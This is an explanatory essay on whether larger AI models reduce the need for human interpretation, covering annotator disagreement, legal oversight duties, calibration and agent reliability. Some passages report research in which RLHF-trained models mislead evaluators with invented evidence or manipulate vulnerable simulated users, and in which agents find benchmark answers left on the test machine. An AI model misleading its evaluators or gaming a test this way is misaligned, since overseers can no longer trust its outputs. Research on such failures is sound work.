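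The disagreement is partly about the word "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a text-only model's representations are meaningless if meaning is reference alone, but arguably meaningful if meaning also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way a word presents its object.

People who only want to use an output can mostly ignore the dispute. Even if readers supply all the meaning, they take no noticeable time to choose the right kind of bat. A lawyer would check "60 days' notice" against the contract the same way under any of these theories. The dispute matters more when only the writer's intention could settle what a sentence means. If a colleague writes that a new policy applies to "major customers", a manager can ask which customers she had in mind. If a model wrote it, the manager can ask the same question, but the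 answer is another output and may not reflect anything that shaped the first one. A better model could still reduce the need for interpretation by naming the customers in the first place.

### Work with no agreed answer

Scholars in the humanities expect interpretation to remain necessary for a different reason. The white paper *Doing AI Differently* describes a "qualitative turn" in AI. Earlier systems mostly produced numbers or worked within narrow limits, while language models produce text and images, which are more like the documents historians and critics study than like equations. In the paper's example from climate policy, scientists agree about the problem, but AI-generated plans for dealing with it often ignore local politics and culture. Even a plan based on a perfect forecast can be unacceptable to the people who have to carry it out.

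In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) develop this into a theory of how to evaluate AI. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, including what makes one interpretation better than another. They identify three challenges, which they call situatedness, plurality and ambiguity.

Situatedness means that an output has meaning only in context. Readers today relate to *Huckleberry Finn* differently than 19th-century Americans did, although the words are the same. Plurality means that several interpretations can be valid at once, because communities make sense of things differently. One group may see bias in what another considers its values. Ambiguity means that interpretations conflict, and that removing the conflict can be a mistake. Software often has to determine whether "light" refers to brightness or weight, but a poet may want the word to mean both.

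If they are right, accuracy has no clear meaning for this kind of work, so scaling can't remove the need for interpretation by increasing accuracy. They propose tests that run over several exchanges, involve people and check whether a response suits its cultural setting.

But Kommers and colleagues also argue that models "do" interpretation. A language model's attention mechanism updates its representation of each word using the words around it. They compare this to the "hermeneutic circle", in which a reader uses the parts of a text to understand the whole and the whole to reread the parts. They warn against confusing this with what human interpreters do. Demichelis's *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (2024) also compares deep learning with hermeneutics, partly to demystify the idea of human-like AI.

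This part of the theory gives some support to the view that scaling will reduce the need for human interpretation. If models interpret, and can learn to do it better, a stronger one could list the plausible readings of a text, identify who would favour each and adapt its answer to the user's circumstances. The user would still have to choose a reading, but that could take much less time than finding the readings. Kommers and colleagues don't measure how long either takes.

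Many cultural outputs also need little interpretation in practice. Someone who asks for a birthday poem can tell within seconds whether it is good enough. People who spend longer on a poem often do so because they enjoy it, so it would be odd to count that time as a burden. The humanities' case is stronger for outputs that affect people who disagree about them, such as a summary of a public consultation or a decision to remove a post.

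Some of the interpretation happens before a system produces any output. *Interpretation; or, AI’s Missing Algorithm*, an essay by a literary scholar, draws on a 2018 article in which the media theorist Florian Cramer argued that data analysis depends on interpretation while hiding it. People interpret when they decide what data to capture and when they correct a system's biases. Cramer suggested, as a historical judgement rather than a count, that "there may never have been as much interpretation going on". Developers can do much of this work once, however many outputs follow, as with AlphaFold.

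### When annotators disagree

Researchers can test part of the argument about plurality by checking whether models reproduce disagreement among people. Much of machine learning relies on annotators, who label examples, such as by marking comments as offensive or not. Developers usually treat the majority's label as the correct answer. If 60 of 100 annotators find a comment offensive, a model that returns "offensive" is scored as correct, and its user never learns that the other 40 disagreed.

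Only some of this disagreement comes from carelessness. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski showed in "Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" (2019) that people still disagreed about what follows from a sentence when the researchers collected more ratings or gave raters more context.

In "What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?" (2020), Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from existing tests of reasoning about everyday sentences. The models tested, all tiny by current standards, were almost perfectly accurate on items where people agreed and barely better than chance where people were most divided. Larger versions of the same models tended to pick the majority answer more often, but on two of the three datasets they were no better at matching the distribution of people's answers.

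In 2025, Jingwei Ni and colleagues tested how well modern language models predict how people will disagree. They compared 60 experimental set-ups across three labelling tasks and included reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models trained to reason through rewards for verifiably correct answers became worse at predicting disagreement, while ordinary chat models improved when the researchers prompted them to think step by step. A likely explanation is that rewarding a single correct answer teaches a model to settle on one, which helps in mathematics but not when several answers are reasonable. If so, the problem lies in the training method rather than the extra computation.

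Developers may be able to fix much of this. Beiduo Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that a few explanations from human annotators made language models considerably better at estimating the spread of opinion. In "Jury Learning" (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues built a system that predicts how each individual annotator would label a comment. The user chooses a "jury", for example by setting how many members come from a particular group, and the system returns the jury's predicted verdict. When content moderators and other practitioners chose diverse juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

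Even if a model could predict every person's opinion perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whose opinions should count on a website. They could decide once for the whole website rather than for each comment.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb put this kind of choice at the centre of their account of AI in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They treat AI as making prediction cheaper. A decision also requires judgement, by which they mean working out how much each possible outcome is worth. When the price of coffee falls, people buy more coffee and more sugar. Cheaper prediction should likewise make judgement more valuable, because people use the two together.

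Suppose an operation succeeds half the time. On a scale of patient wellbeing, not operating scores 0 and a failed operation scores −8. Half of patients badly want to run again, and for them a success scores 10. The other half would gain little and hate the long recovery, so even a success scores −4. In this example, judgement means finding out which group the surgeon's patient belongs to.

Without prediction or judgement, the surgeon shouldn't operate, because the average result is negative. With judgement alone, she operates only on the keen patients, who gain (½ × 10) − (½ × 8) = 1 point on average, or 0.5 points averaged across all patients. With perfect prediction alone, she operates whenever the operation will succeed. A success is worth 3 points to the average patient, so the average gain is ½ × 3 = 1.5 points. With both, she operates only on keen patients for whom the operation will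 succeed, and the average gain is ¼ × 10 = 2.5 points. Judgement therefore adds 0.5 points without prediction and 1 point with it.

But if the recovery were easier, so that a success was worth 2 to the reluctant patients instead of −4, perfect prediction would make judgement worthless, because everyone for whom the operation would succeed should have it and nobody would need to ask what the patient wanted.

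| Average gain per patient | Hard recovery | Easier recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Judgement only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perfect prediction only | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both | 2.5 | 3 |
| What judgement adds without prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What judgement adds with perfect prediction | 1 | 0 |

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb showed in "Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence" (2019) that better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgement and lowers the value of others. They also showed that people sometimes delegate a decision to a machine even though human input would improve it.

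The argument also fails to show a growing need for people when someone can state the values in advance. A bank can decide once how many false alarms it will accept to stop one fraudulent payment, and software can then apply that decision to every transaction. A machine might also learn to predict the judgement itself. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, already predicts many human choices, and an assistant with enough information about a patient might predict whether she would want the operation. She may still want to decide for herself, but because it is her body rather than because she is better at predicting her own preferences.

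People also won't necessarily spend more hours on judgement when it becomes more valuable. The hours increase if easily available predictions lead people to consider many decisions they used to settle by habit, and each one needs fresh thought, but they fall if one person's judgement can be applied to thousands of cases.

### Who answers for an output

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge accepted that lawyers could use AI but held them responsible for checking what they submitted. The following year a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

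The need for interpretation differed in these cases. The lawyers had a duty to check their filing. Air Canada had no general duty to have someone read each answer before a customer saw it, but it had to pay when an answer was wrong. A company in that position can reasonably stop checking once errors become rare enough, as in Lijo's calculation, whereas a duty to check can remain however accurate the system becomes.

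Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't depend on how accurate the system is. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

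Much depends on how "solely" is interpreted, because a company could have an employee approve every decision without reading it. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, and found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic.

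Later that year the EU's Court of Justice considered the reverse situation, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

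Under the ruling, the legal position depends on how people use an output. A lender that always follows the score, rather than interpreting it alongside other evidence, has in effect left the decision to the agency. If scaling makes a score more accurate, lenders have more reason to follow it, which makes the score more likely to count as an automated decision under Article 22. The article's exceptions still apply, so the ruling doesn't require a person to review every loan.

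### The duty to make outputs interpretable

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates interpretation directly. Article 13 requires developers to make "high-risk" systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medical devices.

Article 14 covers the people who oversee a system. Its design must allow them, to an extent that suits the circumstances, to:

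- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so a developer can't avoid these duties by showing a low error rate. The Act requires that people be able to interpret outputs and intervene, but it doesn't generally require someone to examine each output, so it is compatible with checking a sample. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. In the workload formula, this rule sets the share of matches needing a person at 100% and doubles the number of readings.

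None of these duties applied to high-risk systems as of October 2026, because the EU had postponed their planned August 2026 start. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. So there is no evidence yet about how much interpretation the Act will produce or whether it will help anyone.

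### Whether human oversight works

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argued that rules of this kind are likely to fail. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Research on people who work with algorithms led Green to conclude that they mostly can't do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and often fail to make decisions more accurate or fair.

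Green also argued that oversight rules can do harm. They let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes, and they let the agency and the developer blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public or its representatives would review this case before the agency could go ahead.

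In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accepted that adding a person to an automated system often fails, but pointed out that correcting errors is only one reason to do it. A person may also be there to treat someone with dignity, give reasons, take responsibility or slow the process down. For example, it may be worthwhile for a judge to explain a sentence to the defendant even if the explanation doesn't make the sentence more accurate. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argued that lawmakers should state which of these roles they want a person to fill, because each requires different skills and working conditions.

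Other scholars have proposed ways to make oversight more effective. Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions should assume overseers will sometimes be incompetent or biased, and use safeguards from democratic government, such as limited terms, group decisions and outside review. According to Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), an overseer must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions and have suitable intentions. An employee who has 30 seconds per case and whose manager discourages overrides would fail at least two of these conditions.

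These replies leave much of Green's criticism unanswered. A person can't usefully take responsibility for an output if they can't tell whether it is acceptable. The studies he relied on also predate the strongest current systems. Better systems might explain a case more clearly to the overseer, but they would give the overseer fewer errors to practise on. Article 14 requires developers to make oversight possible, but it doesn't specify how to test whether overseers catch mistakes.

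## Whether people can tell when a larger model is wrong, 2022 to 2026

Overseers catch a mistake only if they expect it or recognise it. If people could tell from a question that a model would probably fail, they could check only those answers. A quick look at each output would be enough if they could recognise wrong answers on sight. Since 2022 researchers have tested both abilities, as well as whether models can themselves warn people of mistakes.

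### Easy questions and hard questions

People often assume that someone who can do hard tasks will get easy ones right, so they don't check the addition of an accountant who can value a complicated merger. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this assumption holds for language models. They compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which came from an open scientific collaboration.

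The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions from basic to graduate level, and did practical tasks such as rewriting a conference timetable. The researchers put each question in 15 different wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusals and text that doesn't answer the question). They also surveyed people about how hard the questions were, and used the results to give each question a difficulty score based on features such as the number of letters in an anagram.

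All the models got worse as questions got harder, so people's sense of difficulty was, on average, a useful guide to errors. But the models also made mistakes on easy questions. No LLaMA model got even 60% right at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy questions. The paper describes models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", though they may get the same sum right when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

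Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model's failures match what people find hard. A model can do worse on harder questions and still have low concordance. For example, two models might each answer half of a set of questions correctly. One gets all of the easier half right and all of the harder half wrong, while the other gets 80% of the easier half and 20% of the harder half right. Both do worse on hard questions, but only the first has a range of questions where nobody needs to check its answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how sharply success falls as difficulty rises, and gave a perfect score only to a model that answers every question correctly up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. They found that models trained to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw models but had lower difficulty concordance.

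### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

The newer models also avoided fewer questions. In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply from the earliest model and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The newer models correctly answered some of the questions that earlier ones had avoided, but gave plausible wrong answers to many others. Avoidance rarely increased with difficulty, so a model was about as likely to answer a question far beyond its ability as one within it.

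Zhou and colleagues measured this with the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question:

**wrong answers / (wrong answers + avoided questions)**

For example, an old model might get 40 of 100 questions right, avoid 40 and get 20 wrong. Wrong answers then make up 20 of its 60 failures, or 33%. A new model might get 60 right, avoid 5 and get 35 wrong, which raises the share to 35 of 40, or 88%. The new model is more accurate, but its user faces 35 wrong answers instead of 20, and fewer obvious failures to serve as a warning.

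Developers made newer models larger and also trained them to follow instructions, in many cases with human feedback. Nine pairs of models help to separate the effects of size and instruction training, because both models in a pair have the same size and original training and only one has the extra training. The extra training greatly reduced avoidance and greatly increased wrong answers. Larger models gave more correct answers but not fewer wrong ones, and among models without the extra training, wrong answers increased considerably with size.

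Only three of the nine pairs, all from LLaMA, isolate the effect of training that included human feedback. The other six come from BLOOM, whose developers used a large collection of example tasks instead of human feedback. The evidence is therefore stronger for instruction training in general than for human feedback.

The change was also less bad than it looks. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that nobody could read as an answer, such as a continuation of the question, rather than caution. Still, users could tell at once that the model had failed. Some of the later models' avoidance was more useful, because they were more likely to say they didn't know. They also gave more consistent results when the wording of a question changed, although some wordings still caused problems at every level of difficulty.

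### What human checkers missed

In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people questions with models' answers and asked them to mark each answer as correct, incorrect, avoidant or "unsure". People accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct, according to *Nature*'s news report on the study. They recognised that some questions were hard but weren't suspicious enough of the answers. The models made few errors and people caught most of them only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to verify, since anyone can check, for example, that a word uses the right letters. The researchers concluded that "relying on human oversight for these systems is a hazard", especially where the truth is critical.

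That conclusion goes further than the survey supports, because most participants weren't experts and some questions were at graduate level. A chemist would catch more errors in chemistry. The participants also had no personal reason to ask the questions, whereas a real user may know the context or try the answer out. But people often use a model because they don't know the subject.

The study also provides little evidence about current systems, because its newest models date from mid-2023 and it left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Giving a model a calculator removes most of its addition errors, whatever its size. The study's general concern has held up better than its particular examples. In "Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?" (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues removed questions with faulty answer keys from 15 popular tests, since a wrong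 key can make a correct model look unreliable. Leading models of the time still made mistakes on simple tasks, including school-level maths problems.

For "Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?" (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people who saw a model answer one question changed their expectations about how it would answer another. They then examined how well models would do if people used them only on questions they expected the models to get right. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people gave it. Seeing the more capable model succeed led people to trust it on questions it got wrong, whereas the weaker model's obvious failures had made them more cautious.

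### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training on human feedback could also make errors harder to spot, because it rewards answers that seem right to the evaluator. In the usual method, people compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Giving a correct answer is usually the easiest way to seem right, but on a hard task it may be easier to give a persuasive one.

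Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

After the training, the models convinced the evaluators more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from about 41% to 65% for the passages and from about 30% to 48% for the programs. Although nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, they sometimes invented or selected evidence to support a wrong answer about a passage. Some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tried and were harder to read.

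The result is now in doubt. In 2025 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They didn't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had worked on a 2024 study in which models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the most vulnerable ones.

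Wen's error rates are therefore weak evidence about the systems people use, especially because the models tested had only about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators were short of time. Developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic test, as they now commonly do in mathematics and programming, or give evaluators machine critics that point out flaws. The incentive matters most where neither method works well and evaluators rely on their own impressions.

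### Calibration

People would need to spot fewer errors themselves if models' answers came with estimates of how likely they were to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and the other half with 60% confidence, and 60% of the first half and 50% of the second are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the average calibration error is 20 points.

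Early results favoured scaling. In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and reported that larger ones were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the format was suitable. Models could also write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, and their estimates improved when they first saw several of their own attempts. The researchers then trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated.

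Later training can undo some of this calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave a calibration error of 0.7 percentage points for the original model on part of a multiple-choice test, and 7.4 points after training with human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar effect, but a simple adjustment to the model's probabilities largely corrected it. The trained model therefore seems to retain information about how likely its answers are to be right, but an ordinary chatbot user sees only text and can't make the adjustment.

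"What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know" (2025), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging because changing the wording costs far less than building a better model.

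### Why models guess

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) that models guess because developers grade them on tests that don't penalize wrong answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know".

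They proposed giving each question a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

**p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)**

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering with an 80% chance of being right then loses 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

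OpenAI's summary of the paper compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scored higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors. The comparison shows that developers can reverse the decline in avoidance that Zhou and colleagues found. But more than half of the newer model's answers were still wrong, so a user would have to check all of them. The questions were chosen because models find them hard, and both models worked without a search engine.

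Kalai and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt that scale alone will stop models guessing. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear only once in the training text and follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, they argued, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. It may also be easier for a small model to identify questions it can't answer. A model that can't answer any questions in Māori can decline them all, while one that can answer some has to estimate whether each answer is likely to be right.

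Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not help people choose which outputs to check. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. People also need discrimination, meaning that the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure discrimination by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

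A model with both properties would make deferral easy, since it could handle the answers it was confident about and pass the rest to people. Its confidence would have to be very high where mistakes are serious. In Lijo's example, where checking stopped being worthwhile at an error rate below 0.85%, people could skip checking a draft only if the model's confidence was above 99.15% and that confidence was justified. They would need hundreds of such drafts to find out whether it was justified.

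### Agents that do the same task twice

Users of an agent may see only the final result of many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured how predictably agents behave as well as how often they succeed. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The researchers tested agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools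 fail at random and asked agents to rate their own confidence after finishing.

They turned the results into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table compares one of the weakest and oldest models with a recent one, using averages over the two sets of tasks from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Metric | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.5 (2026) | Range across 15 agents |
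|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome when repeating a task | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Same types of action | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Similar cost and time | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.76–0.96 |
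| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Calibration and discrimination combined (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Mildness of violations | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39–0.88 |
| *Accuracy, for comparison* | *16.7%* | *71.1%* | *16.7–80.0%* |

### Known failures and random failures

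If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, its score for repeating the same outcome is (2*p* − 1)². This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

Suppose a company gives two agents the same 100 tasks every day, and both succeed 80% of the time. The first agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on each task and 0.36 overall. The second always succeeds on 80 of the tasks and always fails on the other 20. It scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 on each task it completes and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1 on each task it fails, so it scores 1 overall.

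After checking the second agent's work for a few days, staff know which 20 tasks it fails. They can do those by hand and stop checking the other 80 as long as nothing changes. The first agent's 20 errors turn up in different places each day, so yesterday's success on a task is no evidence that today's result is right, and staff have to check all 100 results. At 10 minutes a check, that takes almost 17 hours a day, compared with a little over three hours to look at only the second agent's 20 bad tasks. The first agent therefore requires five times as much interpretive work, although the two are equally accurate.

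The advantage depends on tasks recurring in much the same form. When every contract is different, there is no list of tasks that the agent is known to fail, so people have to judge by the task's difficulty or the agent's confidence. Random errors, unlike fixed ones, show up when someone runs the task again. If the first agent's runs are independent, at least three out of five will be right about 94% of the time, and disagreement between them is a warning. On tasks it fails, the second agent returns the same wrong answer every time. Repetition is unsuitable for actions such as issuing a refund, because each run would carry out the action again.

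A high consistency score isn't always a good sign either. Princeton's *Benchmark* page gives Claude 3 Haiku an outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA, as high as any agent's, but mostly because it kept failing. Its accuracy was 12.9%.

### How reliable the agents were

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that over two years accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways and doesn't always take the same one. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable, though their reliability rose more slowly than their accuracy.

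The agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats but were more sensitive to rewording, even when the meaning stayed the same. They also broke fewer rules than before. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund. A language model judged these violations, so its mistakes affect the safety scores.

Calibration improved most clearly. Discrimination, which people need to choose what to check, improved less. On GAIA, Princeton gives Claude 3 Haiku 0.38 for calibration and 0.73 for discrimination, compared with 0.88 and 0.76 for GPT-5.5. The newer model's confidence was much closer to its overall success rate, but was hardly better at distinguishing its failures from its successes. The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80% of the time across both sets of tasks, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, so using its confidence to decide which results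 to check would be little better than choosing at random.

The results on consistency are more encouraging than the researchers' summary suggests. The most accurate agent on GAIA succeeded 79.2% of the time and scored 0.84 for repeating its outcomes. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have scored about 0.34, or 0.47 after allowing for how five runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. A task scores 0.36 if one result in five differs from the others and 0.04 if the results split three to two, so an average of 0.84 means that the agent had mixed results on between about a sixth and a quarter of the tasks and got the same result all five times on the rest. It was much closer to the agent with known failures than to the one with random failures. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.60, had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of tasks.

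An earlier version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were. According to Princeton, an error in the formula gave a consistency score of zero to every task whose five results weren't identical, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. The final version corrected the error and also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that had copied them.

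One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a good enough model won't need it. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and its confidence is right if it always reports 100%. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect that to remain true as researchers design harder ones. Their own data partly support the objection, because the four most accurate agents had the highest outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. Outcome consistency rises almost automatically as accuracy approaches 100%, so scaling may well solve the problem on routine tasks that agents have nearly mastered.

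The researchers also argue that reliability matters less when a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect, as with coding assistants, than when the agent acts alone. This is true if the reviewer catches the errors, but participants in the survey by Zhou and colleagues often didn't. An agent that is usually right but can't flag its own failures also gives a reviewer little help in deciding where to look.

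## Understanding how a larger model reached its output, 2022 to 2026

People who can't tell whether an answer is wrong by reading it might learn more from how the model reached it. Explanations of the model's reasoning would reduce the need for human interpretation if they were quicker to read than the outputs are to check and stayed accurate as models grew.

### Why explanations lose detail

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argued that larger models are harder to explain because an explanation compresses what the model did. An explanation has to be short to avoid overwhelming people, but the number of parameters behind a prediction has no such limit. Anything less than a full record of the parameters and the model's internal activity leaves something out, so fifty words about a model with 100 billion parameters omit far more than fifty words about one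 with 100 million. People can't study the training data instead, because a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through the text behind GPT-3.

An explanation can omit a lot of detail and still include what matters. "My bus was cancelled" explains why someone was late without describing their brain, and engineers model the flow of water with equations that ignore its particles. But it is hard to know whether the omitted detail was important. Some popular methods explain a simpler model that gives similar answers, without looking inside the original, so the two may work differently.

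Sarkar concluded that explanations may never catch up with the complexity of models, but that this matters less than it seems because people can use a model nobody has explained, or even one that is wrong. Astronomers accurately predicted the planets' movements for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. A spellchecker limited to its dictionary is still useful to someone who can fix the remaining mistakes by hand. Most uses of AI are similarly mundane, and studies of recommendation systems and search suggestions found that people rarely wanted explanations.

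The spelling example works because the user can easily see what the program got wrong. She could not easily see the errors in a medical diagnosis. People can therefore often do without explanations, as Sarkar argues, but this is partly because they interpret the outputs themselves.

### Explanation as a means to an end

The philosopher Maya Krishnan had already questioned the demand for explanation in "Against Interpretability" (2020). She argued that people usually want explanations for another purpose, such as making sure that a decision is justified or that an algorithm doesn't discriminate, and that they can often achieve that purpose in other ways. On this view, a bank can test a loan model for discrimination by comparing its decisions across groups and examining its training data, without knowing how the model combines its inputs. The breast-screening trials likewise measured whether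 the software helped without explaining its scores.

Explanation is more useful for finding mistakes that nobody thought to test for. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model made of readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care, but a hospital that used the rule to send them home would have endangered them. Anyone who suspected the problem could have found it by checking the predictions for asthma patients, but reading the rules revealed it to people who had no reason to suspect it. They had to read the rules only once, however many patients the model later assessed.

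Each explanation of an individual output has to be useful enough to justify the effort. In "Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?" (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported the same year that people who could see how a model calculated apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

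### Single units in vision models

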